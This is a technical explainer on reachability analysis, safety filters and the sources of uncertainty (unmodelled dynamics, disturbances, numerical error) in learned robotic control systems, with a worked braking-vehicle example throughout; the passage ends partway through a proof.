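# Sources of uncertainty in learned control systems: unmodelled dynamics, disturbances and numerical error

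## How reachability analysis produces a safety guarantee

A learned control system is a machine, such as a drone, a walking robot or a car, that operates partly through a component fitted to data. Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that works out which states such a machine can reach, and from which states it can still avoid an accident. A simulation follows one trajectory at a time, whereas a reachability calculation covers every trajectory that starts in a given region, under every command and disturbance the analyst allows. Engineers can therefore treat its result as a guarantee, provided that its assumptions hold.

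### States, controls, disturbances and failures

The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers, typically positions and speeds, that is enough to predict the machine's motion. The *control* $u$ is what the machine can adjust at each moment, within the limits of its motors or brakes. A *disturbance* $d$ is an outside influence on the motion, such as wind or the slope of a road. The law of motion $\dot{x} = f(x,u,d)$ gives the rate at which the state changes. The *failure set* $\mathcal{F}$ contains the states that must never occur, such as those in which a robot overlaps an obstacle.

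Many authors use the word "disturbance" more loosely. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) let one disturbance variable stand for wind, motor wear and errors in the model. The mathematics is the same in each case, but the differences between these sources matter when someone has to find a bound for the variable.

A vehicle braking before a wall is a simple enough example to solve by hand. Its state is the distance $p$ to the wall and the speed $v$. Its control is the deceleration, which can range from zero to $a = 5$ m/s², and there is no disturbance. Failure means $p \le 0$. At full braking from 10 m/s, the vehicle stops in 2 seconds and covers $v^2/(2a) = 10$ m. If it is moving at 10 m/s when it is 8 m from the wall, it has not yet failed, but a collision is already certain.

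In some of these systems, the model of motion is learned. Wang, Borquez and Bansal trained several neural networks to predict the motion of a simulated pendulum and of a small wheeled robot, then ran the safety analysis on the networks' average (*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, 2024). In other systems, the model comes from physics and the controller is learned. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues had a quadrotor learn by trial and error to follow a vertical path close to the ground (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, 2017). The safety calculation can also be learned. It centres on the value function, which takes a lot of computation to find on a grid. Ganai, Gao and Herbert report that grid methods are used in practice on systems with at most six state variables (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*,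 2024). For larger systems, a neural network can approximate the value function, as Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal did for a four-legged robot (*Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, 2024).

### Reachable sets, tubes and the safe set

The forward reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, over all allowed initial states, inputs and disturbances. If none of these sets touches the failure set up to a horizon $T$, the system is safe for that long. The check must cover every time up to $T$, because a vehicle that drove through an obstacle and out the other side would pass a check made only at the final instant. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a reachable *set*, which concerns one instant, from a reachable *tube*, which covers a whole interval.

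Forward sets suit a system whose controller is already fixed. To find out what a controller should do, analysts work backwards from the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains all states from which the disturbance can force the system into failure within the given time, whatever the controller does. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) gives an air traffic example in which failure means two aircraft coming within five miles of each other. The tube stretches many miles ahead of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward.

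The states outside the tube form the safe set. From each of them, some controller can avoid failure against every disturbance allowed in the analysis. For the braking vehicle, the tube is the region $p \le v^2/(2a)$, provided the horizon is long enough for the vehicle to stop. Small safe sets are easy to find but of little use. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot that never moves never collides, and recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderate traffic. Engineers want the largest safe set and a controller that keeps the system inside it.

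### The game and its value function

To compute the tube, analysts turn a yes-or-no question (does the system fail?) into a question of distance (how close does it come?). They choose a function $\ell(x)$ that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The signed distance to the failure set will do, and for the vehicle $\ell$ is simply $p$. The smallest value of $\ell$ along a trajectory measures its closest approach to failure. A good controller makes that smallest value as large as possible, and the worst disturbance makes it as small as possible. Control theorists treat the two as opponents in a game, whose outcome is the value function:

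$$V(x,t) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \sup_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \ell\big(\xi(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\xi(\tau)$ is the state at time $\tau$ on the trajectory that starts from $x$ at time $t$. The supremum corresponds to the best control signal $u(\cdot)$ and the infimum to the worst disturbance strategy $\gamma$. A strategy assigns a disturbance to each control signal, and the disturbance at any moment may depend only on the control up to and including that moment.

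This arrangement favours the disturbance slightly, since it can respond to the command of the same instant. Wind does not react to a pilot, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one of all the possible winds will happen to be the worst for the commands given, and solving the game finds that wind. Mitchell and colleagues accept the advantage because it can make the unsafe region too large but never too small. They also note that the strategy may switch the disturbance from one extreme to the other at any instant, which may be far too pessimistic for a quantity that stays constant or drifts slowly, such as a vehicle's mass.

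Nobody can search through all signals and strategies directly. The value function is, however, the solution of a differential condition, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which a computer can solve backwards from the end of the horizon. Wang and colleagues state it in this form:

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}(x,t) + \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla V(x,t) \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; \ell(x) - V(x,t) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x)$$

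Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of available controls, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the uncertainty set, which is bounded and assumed to contain the disturbance. The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction that increases safety fastest, and its dot product with the velocity $f$ is the rate at which motion changes the value. The max-min expression, called the Hamiltonian, is that rate under the best available control and the worst disturbance in $\mathcal{D}$. The condition at time $T$ holds because no time remains, so the closest approach is the present distance.

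The smaller of the two terms in braces equals zero, so neither can be negative. The second term therefore keeps $V$ from exceeding $\ell$, which means the closest approach cannot be farther away than the present distance. Without this term, a trajectory could enter the failure set, leave again and count as safe. Where $V$ is strictly below $\ell$, the worst moment is still to come and the first term must be zero, so the value stays constant under the best control and the worst disturbance.

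The braking vehicle shows this at work. While it brakes, its closest approach to the wall is the gap left when it stops, so

$$V = p - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The distance shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $u$, so the value $V$ changes at rate $-v + vu/a$. Over the available braking, this rate is largest at $u = a$, where it is zero. $V$ does not depend on time, and $\ell - V = v^2/(2a)$ is never negative, so the inequality holds. The maximisation also gives the safe control, which is to brake fully.

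### From the sign of the value to a safety filter

A positive value means that the state is safe, and a value of zero or less means that it is not. This interpretation relies on a theorem. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier statements of the theorem left out required conditions. The failure set must include its boundary, and the velocities that the disturbance can produce at a given state and control must form a convex set. The second condition holds if the disturbance enters the law of motion linearly and the set of possible disturbances is convex.

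In their counterexample, a system drifts steadily towards a single forbidden point. The control pushes it sideways with any strength between −1 and 1, while the disturbance pushes with exactly −1 or exactly 1. When the system is directly in line with the point, the value is zero and the older theorem classes the state as unsafe. Yet the controller can always avoid the point. It can do nothing until the disturbance pushes the system off the line, which must happen because the disturbance is never zero, and then push at full strength towards the same side. The disturbance can at most cancel that push, so the system never returns to the line. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about such cases, and here the error is on the cautious side.

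The sign convention itself varies in the literature. Ganai and colleagues, for instance, let a positive value mean danger.

Once the value function is available, it can supervise any controller. The rule that Fisac and colleagues use is short:

$$\text{apply } \begin{cases} \text{the learned controller's command} & \text{if } V(x) > 0,\\ \text{the safe control} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Such a rule is called a *safety filter*. It leaves the learned controller's actions unchanged well inside the safe set and switches to the safe control only at the boundary. The safety argument uses only the law of motion, the disturbance set and the value function, so it holds even if the learned controller is half-trained or bad.

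Suppose the vehicle is 25 m from the wall at 10 m/s and a learned controller lets it coast. The value starts at 15 m and falls by 10 m every second. A filter that switches at zero would start braking 10 m from the wall and stop the vehicle against it, which counts as failure when $p \le 0$ is forbidden. Fisac and colleagues define failure to exclude the boundary, so under their definition switching at zero is in time. They also prove that the safe control can keep the system within any region where the value is at least a chosen non-negative number. An engineer can therefore switch at 1 m instead. The vehicle then coasts for 1.4 seconds, starts braking at 11 m and stops 1 m short of the wall.

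Some margin of this kind is unavoidable in practice, because the coasting vehicle's value can fall by 1 m between checks when the filter checks the state ten times a second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, lists further requirements: recent state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching.

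A less intrusive filter would change the learned command just enough to keep the value from falling below zero. Fisac and colleagues prefer the full safe control because it gives the largest predicted gain in value, which is useful when the model may be wrong.

### Set propagation

The Hamilton-Jacobi approach handles nonlinear motion, an adversarial disturbance and sets of any shape, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Set propagation is faster but less general. It carries a simple shape forward one time step at a time and compares each result with the failure set.

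A common choice of shape is the zonotope, a symmetric polytope. Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation*, define it by a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$, its generators:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i g_i \;\Big|\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \Big\}$$

To apply a matrix to a zonotope, one multiplies the centre and each generator by it. The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes, written $\oplus$, contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, and to form it one adds the centres and merges the lists of generators. One step of a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$ needs nothing else:

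$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = A\,\mathcal{R}_k \oplus B\,\mathcal{U}$$

*zonoLAB* (2023), a toolbox for the programming language MATLAB, carries out the step with its ordinary multiplication and addition operators.

In the vehicle example with half-second steps, the distance after one step is $p - 0.5v + 0.125u$ and the speed is $v - 0.5u$. The vehicle starts between 14.5 and 15.5 m from the wall at 9.8 to 10.2 m/s, with a braking command between 4.6 and 5 m/s² that stays constant during the step. The starting zonotope has centre $(15, 10)$ and generators $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.2)$. After the step, the centre is $(10.6, 7.6)$ and the generators are $(0.5, 0)$, $(-0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.025, -0.1)$, the last of which comes from the uncertain braking. Adding the absolute values of the generator entries in each coordinate gives distances from 9.975 to 11.225 m and speeds from 7.3 to 7.9 m/s. The second generator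 now slants because a vehicle that started faster is also closer to the wall, a connection that a box of intervals would lose.

Each step covers only the instant at which it ends. To cover the time between, Bjørn and colleagues enclose every state the system can reach during one step in an enlarged zonotope, then propagate that enclosure. The result is an over-approximation, a set guaranteed to contain the exact reachable set. If the larger set avoids the failure set, the exact one does too. An overlap with the failure set is inconclusive, because it may lie entirely in the part added by the approximation. Each step also adds generators, and the usual remedy is to occasionally replace the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer generators.

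A learned model fits into the same scheme. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Optimal Input Design* (2026) replaces the matrices $A$ and $B$ by a whole set of matrices $\mathcal{M}$ derived from measurements, and adds a set $\mathcal{W}$ for noise:

$$\mathcal{R}_{k+1} = \mathcal{M}\,(\mathcal{R}_k \times \mathcal{U}_k) \oplus \mathcal{W}$$

The product of a set of matrices and a set of states is not generally a zonotope, so the method encloses the product in a zonotope that is somewhat larger.

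### The conditions attached to every guarantee

Both approaches guarantee that the system avoids the failure set from every state in the computed safe set, provided that the model is right to within its stated error, every disturbance stays inside the assumed set, and the calculation is exact or errs only on the safe side. Hsu and colleagues point to these conditions in answer to the complaint that such guarantees promise absolute safety. In their view, a guarantee defines the conditions under which a specified kind of failure will not happen, much as makers of self-driving cars specify the roads and weather for which they designed a vehicle.

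Wang and colleagues show in a lemma that the computed safe set lies inside the real one if, at every state, the true difference between the real and the learned law of motion lies within the assumed bounds. This condition is hard to meet for a model fitted to a finite amount of data. Fisac and colleagues show that a weaker condition can suffice. The bound has to hold only on one surface of constant, non-negative value, because a continuous trajectory can leave a region only by crossing its boundary. The safe control then keeps the system within that surface, although engineers still need another way to determine on which surface the bound holds.

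Widening the uncertainty set to allow for larger errors makes it more likely to contain the real ones, but it also shrinks the safe set, so the filter overrides the learned controller more often. If the uncertainty set is too narrow, the controller has more freedom, but the computed guarantee may not apply to the real machine.

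## The three sources of uncertainty and what distinguishes them

A safety guarantee can fail through model error, disturbances or numerical error. Model error and disturbances both change the motion of the machine, and the real law of motion contains a term for each:

$$\dot{x} = \hat{f}(x,u) + e(x,u) + d$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the model, $e$ is the model error (or unmodelled dynamics) and $d$ is the disturbance. Numerical error is absent from this equation because, for a given control, it has no effect on how the machine moves. It affects the answer to the safety problem:

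$$\tilde{V}(x,t) = V(x,t) + \varepsilon(x,t)$$

$V$ is the exact value function for the stated model and bounds, $\tilde{V}$ is the function the computer returns, and $\varepsilon$ is the numerical error. The error is dangerous when $\varepsilon$ is positive, because it makes a state look safer than it is.

### A test for each source

Model error depends only on the state and the control, so it is the same each time engineers return the machine to the same state and apply the same control. A disturbance can change between two such runs. Engineers can find numerical error without running the machine, by solving the same safety problem again with a finer grid or a shorter time step. Any change in the answer comes from the solver.

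Suppose the brakes of the vehicle in the earlier example have worn and now deliver only 90% of the commanded deceleration. The model predicts $\dot{v} = -u$, but the real vehicle follows $\dot{v} = -0.9u$. The model error is $0.1u$, which is 0.5 m/s² at full braking and zero when the vehicle coasts, and it recurs at every stop. Suppose instead that the brakes are sound but the road slopes downhill at about 5%. Gravity then reduces the deceleration by 0.5 m/s², but this loss disappears when the vehicle is on a level road.

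The repetition test works only if the surroundings vary between runs as much as they will in use. Ten stops on the same hill would give the same residual (measured motion minus predicted motion) each time, so the slope would look like model error. That classification would be right for a shuttle that always brakes before the same wall, because the slope is then a fixed function of the position $p$ and belongs in the model. The slope is a disturbance if the vehicle is a car that will meet other hills. Wear raises the opposite problem, because the brakes behave the same way throughout an afternoon but change over a year.

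Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos (2022) give an example of numerical error in *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods*. They solved a pursuit game between two vehicles on a grid with 21 points along each axis. At one state the computed value was 0.025, meaning that the pursued vehicle escapes, but simulating the vehicles with the steering commands from the same calculation gave −0.01, a capture. The vehicles and their surroundings had not changed, so the discrepancy came from the calculation. The state may still be safe, because better steering might have let the pursued vehicle escape. But a filter would use the computed steering, so its guarantee would have failed.

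### Where each source enters and what reduces it

| | Model error | Disturbance | Numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | The law of motion, as $e(x,u)$ | The law of motion, as $d$ | The computed value or reachable set, as $\varepsilon(x,t)$ |
| Does more data on the motion reduce it? | Yes, at states and controls that the data cover | No, but data give a better estimate of its limits | No |
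| Does better sensing reduce it? | Only indirectly, through cleaner data | Yes, if a sensor measures it in time to respond | No |
| Does more computing reduce it? | No, once the model has been fitted | No | Yes |
| Does it depend on the control? | Usually | Usually not | No, only on state and time |

The drone in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao et al., 2022) illustrates the difference in the last row. Its next state is the model's prediction, plus an error that depends on the state and the control, plus random noise that depends on neither. The error arises because the drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. If the model uses a mass of 1 kg and the true mass is 0.75 kg, a thrust of 5 newtons accelerates a drone at rest by 6.7 m/s² instead of the predicted 5, while zero thrust produces no error. The noise represents wind. Badings and colleagues describe the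 wind by probabilities, which weather data can supply, and the mass by a range, because they don't know how likely each value is.

Some disturbances depend on the control. A patch of ice reduces the braking force by a fraction, so the loss is greater under hard braking than gentle braking, and zero when the vehicle coasts. On any single patch, the effect resembles that of worn brakes, but it varies from one run to the next.

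Hsu and colleagues use one disturbance variable to represent all uncertainty, which is sound for the safety game because the game needs only a bound that holds. The distinction between sources matters when the resulting safe set is too small to be useful, because an engineer must then decide whether to collect data, install a sensor or buy computing time, and two of those may not help.

### Learned controllers and learned models

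A neural network that steers a machine may seem to be a further source of uncertainty, since people find its choices hard to explain. Once training has ended and the weights are fixed, however, the controller is a known function $\pi$. Anyone who has the weights can compute its command at any state, and the law of motion becomes

$$\dot{x} = \hat{f}(x,\pi(x)) + e(x,\pi(x)) + d.$$

The controller may be a bad one, but we know what command it gives in any one state. Set propagation requires the range of its commands over a whole set of states, which is harder to find. In the earlier zonotope calculation, the braking command lay between 4.6 and 5 m/s². Suppose these limits came from a program that bounds a network's output, and the network's true commands over the starting set range only from 4.7 to 4.9 m/s². The extra width is numerical error, which a better bounding program would remove without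 new measurements.

A learned model is also a fixed function after training, but it is meant to match the real law of motion, which nobody knows exactly. Computing the network's output exactly does not show how far the real machine departs from it. A learned model therefore adds model error, as well as any numerical error from bounding its output. A learned value function adds only numerical error, because it approximates the solution to a problem that the analyst has fully specified.

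This reasoning assumes that the controller receives the state and does not change. A controller that keeps learning during operation becomes a different function over time. One that works from camera images may give different commands at the same position and speed because the light has changed. In either case, the analyst can rely on a safety filter or treat the variation in the command as a disturbance.

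### Cases that fit the scheme badly

Other authors divide the subject differently. Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, list five sources of uncertainty about the future state of a system:

- the initial condition;
- process noise, which acts on the motion at every instant;
- partial observation, which covers both sensor noise and quantities that no sensor measures;
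- parameters with unknown values;
- a model with the wrong structure.

Process noise is a disturbance. Unknown parameters, such as the brake gain, are model error, as are most structural errors, such as a friction law of the wrong form. These categories do not always match those used elsewhere. For example, Sale and colleagues count an outside force that the model leaves out as a structural fault, whereas here it is a disturbance if it can change between identical runs. The table has no column for the initial condition or partial observation because they concern the state, not the law of motion.

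Forward reachable sets already allow for an **uncertain initial state**, and a safety filter can use the lowest value among all the states the machine might be in. Suppose the vehicle's sensors give its distance to within 0.5 m and its speed to within 0.2 m/s. When the measured speed is 10 m/s, the true speed may be 10.2 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 10.4 m. The filter must therefore begin braking when the measured distance is 10.9 m, because the true distance may be 0.5 m shorter.

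**Measurement noise** makes the present state uncertain during operation. It also contaminates the data used to fit the model, because two runs with identical motion give different readings, and the difference looks like a disturbance. Although the noise exerts no force on the vehicle, it can alter the motion if the controller reacts to false readings. An analyst may then treat the resulting command error as a disturbance.

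**Hidden state variables** can cause either disturbances or model error, depending on whether the state includes them. Brakes, for example, lose force as they heat up. If the state contains only distance and speed, two stops that look identical can differ because the brakes were hot in one of them, so the repetition test indicates a disturbance. If engineers add temperature to the state, the effect becomes repeatable model error, which they can fit. They can also cover the effect with a bounded disturbance and avoid measuring temperature, but this is overly cautious because the worst-case game would let the brakes switch between hot and cold at any instant. Mitchell and colleagues noted the same problem for a vehicle's mass.

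**Another agent's behaviour** is usually a disturbance. Vertovec and colleagues treat one vehicle's turning rate as the control and the other's as the disturbance, with the same limit on each. The analysis requires no knowledge of the other driver's intentions, and the strategies in the game already allow that driver to react. But it assumes that the driver will cause a collision if one is possible, which is far too cautious for ordinary traffic. If the other vehicle follows a fixed program that depends only on both vehicles' positions and speeds, its behaviour is repeatable and could become part of the model.

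### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Machine learning research commonly divides uncertainty into two types. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which further information can in principle reduce (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2019). They compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may think both answers equally likely in each case, but can look up the word in a dictionary.

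Model error is often epistemic and disturbances are often aleatoric, but the labels depend on how the analyst sets up the problem. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes of objects overlap when described by one feature but separate completely when a second is added, so the apparent randomness came from missing information. Similarly, road slope varies unpredictably from run to run for a car without a sensor, but a car with an inclinometer can measure the slope and adjust its braking. Sale and colleagues use the example of a pendulum's starting angle. Uncertainty about the angle is epistemic if it is a fixed quantity that someone measured badly, and aleatoric if a person releases the pendulum slightly differently each time.

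They consider the distinction most useful in control, where acting on a system can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A reachable set must contain every allowed outcome, whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Numerical error is epistemic in the sense that an exact answer exists but is unknown, although experiments on the machine cannot reveal it.

Epistemic uncertainty may persist even with a large amount of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small example. A hidden fair coin determines the outcome at location 1, but all the training data come from location 0, where the outcomes are unrelated coin tosses. The uncertainty about location 1 stays at exactly one bit however many samples come from location 0, but one observation at location 1 removes it. Young concludes that one should call uncertainty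 reducible only with respect to a particular way of gathering data.

The worn brakes show the same effect. Their model error is $0.1u$, which is zero when the vehicle coasts, so no amount of coasting data would reveal the fault, but a single firm stop on a level road would. The "yes" for data in the table therefore applies only where the data cover the relevant states and controls.

Sale and colleagues describe a structural version of the problem. A linear model of a pendulum is very accurate for small swings, and no amount of data from small swings would reveal a flaw in it. But no choice of parameters allows it to represent a pendulum that goes over the top. Data from large swings would expose this failure, but fixing it would require a nonlinear model.

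### Which source dominates over time

How much each source matters also depends on the time horizon. Sale and colleagues argue, without measuring the effects, that the initial condition often dominates over short horizons, that process noise and imperfect observation gain importance over intermediate ones, and that parameters and structure tend to dominate over long ones. They reason that the initial condition eventually stops affecting many systems, which settle into a long-run behaviour determined by their parameters and structure.

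A similar result holds for the braking vehicle. Suppose its starting distance is uncertain by 0.5 m and its starting speed by 0.2 m/s. After $t$ seconds, these contribute up to $0.5 + 0.2t$ metres of position uncertainty, while a brake loss of 0.5 m/s² contributes $0.25t^2$ metres. After half a second, the uncertain start contributes up to 0.6 m and the brake loss 0.06 m. The brake loss becomes the larger contribution after about 1.9 seconds, just before the vehicle stops.

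However, a steady slope that reduces deceleration by 0.5 m/s² displaces the vehicle exactly as much as the brake loss does, so its effect is not intermediate. Sale and colleagues' order applies to noise that is random at each instant, so that its effects partly cancel, whereas the worst-case disturbance in a safety game can stay at its limit throughout.

Their own pendulum is another exception. They simulated 60 pendulums from the same starting point with different amounts of damping. The trajectories spread apart and then converged, because every pendulum came to rest in the same position. For safety, the temporary spread may matter more than the final convergence, because the value function records the closest approach to failure during the run.

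### Numerical error in published lists

Sale and colleagues do not list numerical error among their five sources of uncertainty. They ask what makes the state of a system uncertain, and a solver's inaccuracy does not change the state. An older list, in Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), includes code uncertainty, which sounds like numerical error. The other items on that list are parameter uncertainty, model inadequacy, residual variability, parametric variability and observation error.

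Model inadequacy is close to model error. The uq4covid *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* reproduces a definition of model inadequacy as the difference between the true *mean* of the real process and the code's output at the true inputs. Using the mean excludes residual variability, the scatter that remains when the conditions are fixed, which corresponds to a random disturbance.

"Code uncertainty" differs from numerical error in the sense used here. It arises when a large program takes too long to run for every input of interest, so its output at the remaining inputs is unknown. Analysts often estimate those outputs with a faster statistical model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (2021) notes that code uncertainty falls to zero when they run the original program instead. The error from a coarse grid would remain, because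 it is part of the original program's output.

Under Kennedy and O'Hagan's definition, numerical error counts as model inadequacy because it contributes to the gap between the code and reality. *Inverse uncertainty quantification of a mechanical model of arterial tissue* (2022) explicitly names numerical errors among the causes of model inadequacy. The 2021 survey, which deals with nuclear reactor codes, includes them in model uncertainty because the two are generally difficult to separate. A list by the engineer Der Kiureghian, which *A Comprehensive guide to Bayesian Convolutional Neural Network with Variational Inference* (2019) reproduces, mentions computational errors, numerical approximations and truncations by name.

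It is reasonable to combine model error and numerical error when only measurements and program output are available, because the difference between them contains both errors. A reachability analyst can also refine the solver while keeping the model fixed, which helps separate the two. Even so, some authors in the field prefer a single quantity. Vertovec and colleagues define the error of the value function to include both numerical error and the effect of any change in the dynamics, the environment or the disturbances.

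### The sources combined

The braking vehicle shows how the sources add up. With model error $e$ and disturbance $d$ at full braking from 10 m/s, its stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2\,(a - e - d)}.$$

| Condition | Deceleration | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct, level road | 5.0 m/s² | 10.0 m |
| Brakes at 90% | 4.5 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| Downhill slope | 4.5 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| Brakes at 90% and downhill slope | 4.0 m/s² | 12.5 m |
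| The same, with a value error of up to 0.3 m | 4.0 m/s² | 12.8 m |

Each fault alone adds 1.1 m to the stopping distance, but both together add 2.5 m, more than the sum. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to deceleration, so losing 0.5 m/s² adds more distance when the vehicle is already braking weakly. An engineer who tested each fault separately and added the two increases would allow 12.2 m, but the vehicle would need 12.5 m and would hit the wall.

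In the earlier example, the filter with a 1 m margin starts to brake 11 m from the wall. The vehicle would reach the wall at 1 m/s with either fault alone, and at about 3.5 m/s with both.

At full braking, the worn brakes and the slope reduce deceleration by the same amount, so a single hard stop is not enough to tell which is present. At a gentler command of 2 m/s², the worn brakes reduce deceleration by 0.2 m/s², while the slope still reduces it by 0.5 m/s². Experimenters can use this difference to estimate how much each contributes.

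The last row of the table allows for a computed value that may be up to 0.3 m too high. The engineer subtracts 0.3 m from every computed value before using it. The filter then starts to brake at 12.5 m, only just in time, if the full error is present, and at 12.8 m if the calculation is exact. Unlike the loss of deceleration, the value error adds directly to the distance, because the value in this example is itself a distance.

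## Unmodelled dynamics and bounds on a learned model's error

A safety calculation needs a bound on how far the real machine can depart from its model. The simplest bound is a single constant. It has to cover the state where the model is worst, so it shrinks the safe set even where the model is accurate. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, instead fit a bound that varies from state to state, using measurements of the machine in operation. Fisac and colleagues later extended the method. In the simplest case, both groups write the real law of motion as

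$$\dot{x} = \hat{f}(x,u) + d(x).$$

Here $d(x)$ is the model error, an unknown function with one fixed value at each state. It is written as $d$ because the safety game treats it as a disturbance. The analysis assumes that $d(x)$ lies in a set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ and uses the worst value in that set. Treating a fixed function as a disturbance is cautious, as it is for a fixed quantity such as a vehicle's mass, but the usual equations still apply. The formula also assumes that the error does not depend on the control, which is false for worn brakes.

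### From measurements to a bound at each state

If the model of the shuttle that always brakes before the same wall leaves out a 5% downhill slope, it overestimates the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². This error can depend only on the distance $p$ to the wall.

Engineers first compute residuals. They record the states and commands, estimate the acceleration from successive speed readings, and subtract the model's prediction. If the model predicts −5 m/s² and the shuttle's estimated acceleration is −4.5 m/s², the residual is 0.5 m/s². Besides model error, a residual includes sensor noise and the effects of any disturbances at that moment, and separating these parts takes further experiments.

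The second step is to estimate the error at states that the machine has not visited. Both groups use a Gaussian process, a probability model over functions that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every point. It rests on a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the errors at two states resemble each other. Their experiments use the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

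The constant $\sigma_f$ is the typical size of the error, and the length $\ell_i$ is the distance over which the error changes noticeably along state variable $i$. The engineers choose these constants, together with the noise level $\sigma_n$, to make the recorded data as probable as possible. Suppose there are $N$ residuals in a list $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$. Let $K$ be the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured states, and $\mathbf{k}_*$ the list of kernel values between those states and a new state $x_*$. If the expected error before any data is zero, the prediction and the variance at $x_*$ are

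$$\bar{d}(x_*) = \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{d}}, \qquad \sigma^2(x_*) = \sigma_f^2 - \mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

With one measurement, the matrices are single numbers. Let $\sigma_f = 0.5$ m/s², $\ell = 4$ m and $\sigma_n = 0.1$ m/s², and suppose the shuttle has measured a residual of 0.5 m/s² at 6 m from the wall.

| Distance from the wall | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Interval of ±2 standard deviations |
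|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0.48 m/s² | 0.10 m/s² | 0.28 to 0.68 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0.29 m/s² | 0.40 m/s² | −0.51 to 1.10 m/s² |
| 18 m | 0.01 m/s² | 0.50 m/s² | −0.99 to 1.01 m/s² |

The last column shows the third step, which turns the prediction into the set $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$. Akametalu and colleagues suggest two standard deviations for 95.5% confidence or three for 99.7%. Fisac and colleagues start by choosing the probability $p$ that the whole error lies in the set. If the error has two independent components and $p$ is 95%, each component must lie in its interval with probability $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 97.5%, which takes about 2.24 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

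The fourth step is to solve the safety game with these intervals. For most machines this requires a grid, and Fisac and colleagues store the resulting value function and safe control in look-up tables. For the shuttle, the worst case at each distance is the upper end of the interval. Before any measurement, this is 1.0 m/s² everywhere, and the worst-case stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 m. If measurements along the whole approach lower it to 0.68 m/s², the worst-case stopping distance falls to 11.6 m, compared with a true distance of 11.1 m.

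Finally, the engineers repeat these steps as data arrive. A second residual of 0.5 m/s², measured at 10 m, narrows the interval there to 0.29–0.68 m/s². They process the data in batches because solving the game on a grid takes a lot of computation, and the computation for the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

The 95% applies to one state at a time. If the errors at ten widely spaced states were independent, there would be only a 60% chance that all ten intervals held. The lemma of Wang and colleagues requires the bound to hold at every state, so a bound that holds with 95% probability at each state seems to give little assurance about a whole journey. The weaker condition that Fisac and colleagues found is therefore important.

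### Why one correct surface is enough

Fisac and colleagues proved that if $d(x)$ lies in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$ at every state where $V(x) = \alpha$, for some level $\alpha \ge 0$, then the safe control keeps the machine in the region $V(x) \ge \alpha$ for all time, however wrong the bound is elsewhere.

1. The state moves continuously and $V$ has no jumps, so the value changes continuously along the machine's path. A machine that starts in the region can leave it only through a state where $V = \alpha$.
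2. With a long enough horizon, $V$ stops changing with time. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality then requires the Hamiltonian to be zero or more. Under the safe control $u^*$, this means that $\nabla V \cdot (\hat{f}(x,u^*) + d) \ge 0$ for every $d$ in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$.
3. On the surface, the true error is one of the values in $\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)$. The real rate of change of $V$ is therefore zero or positive there.
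4. The value cannot fall through $\alpha$, so the machine either turns back or moves along the surface.

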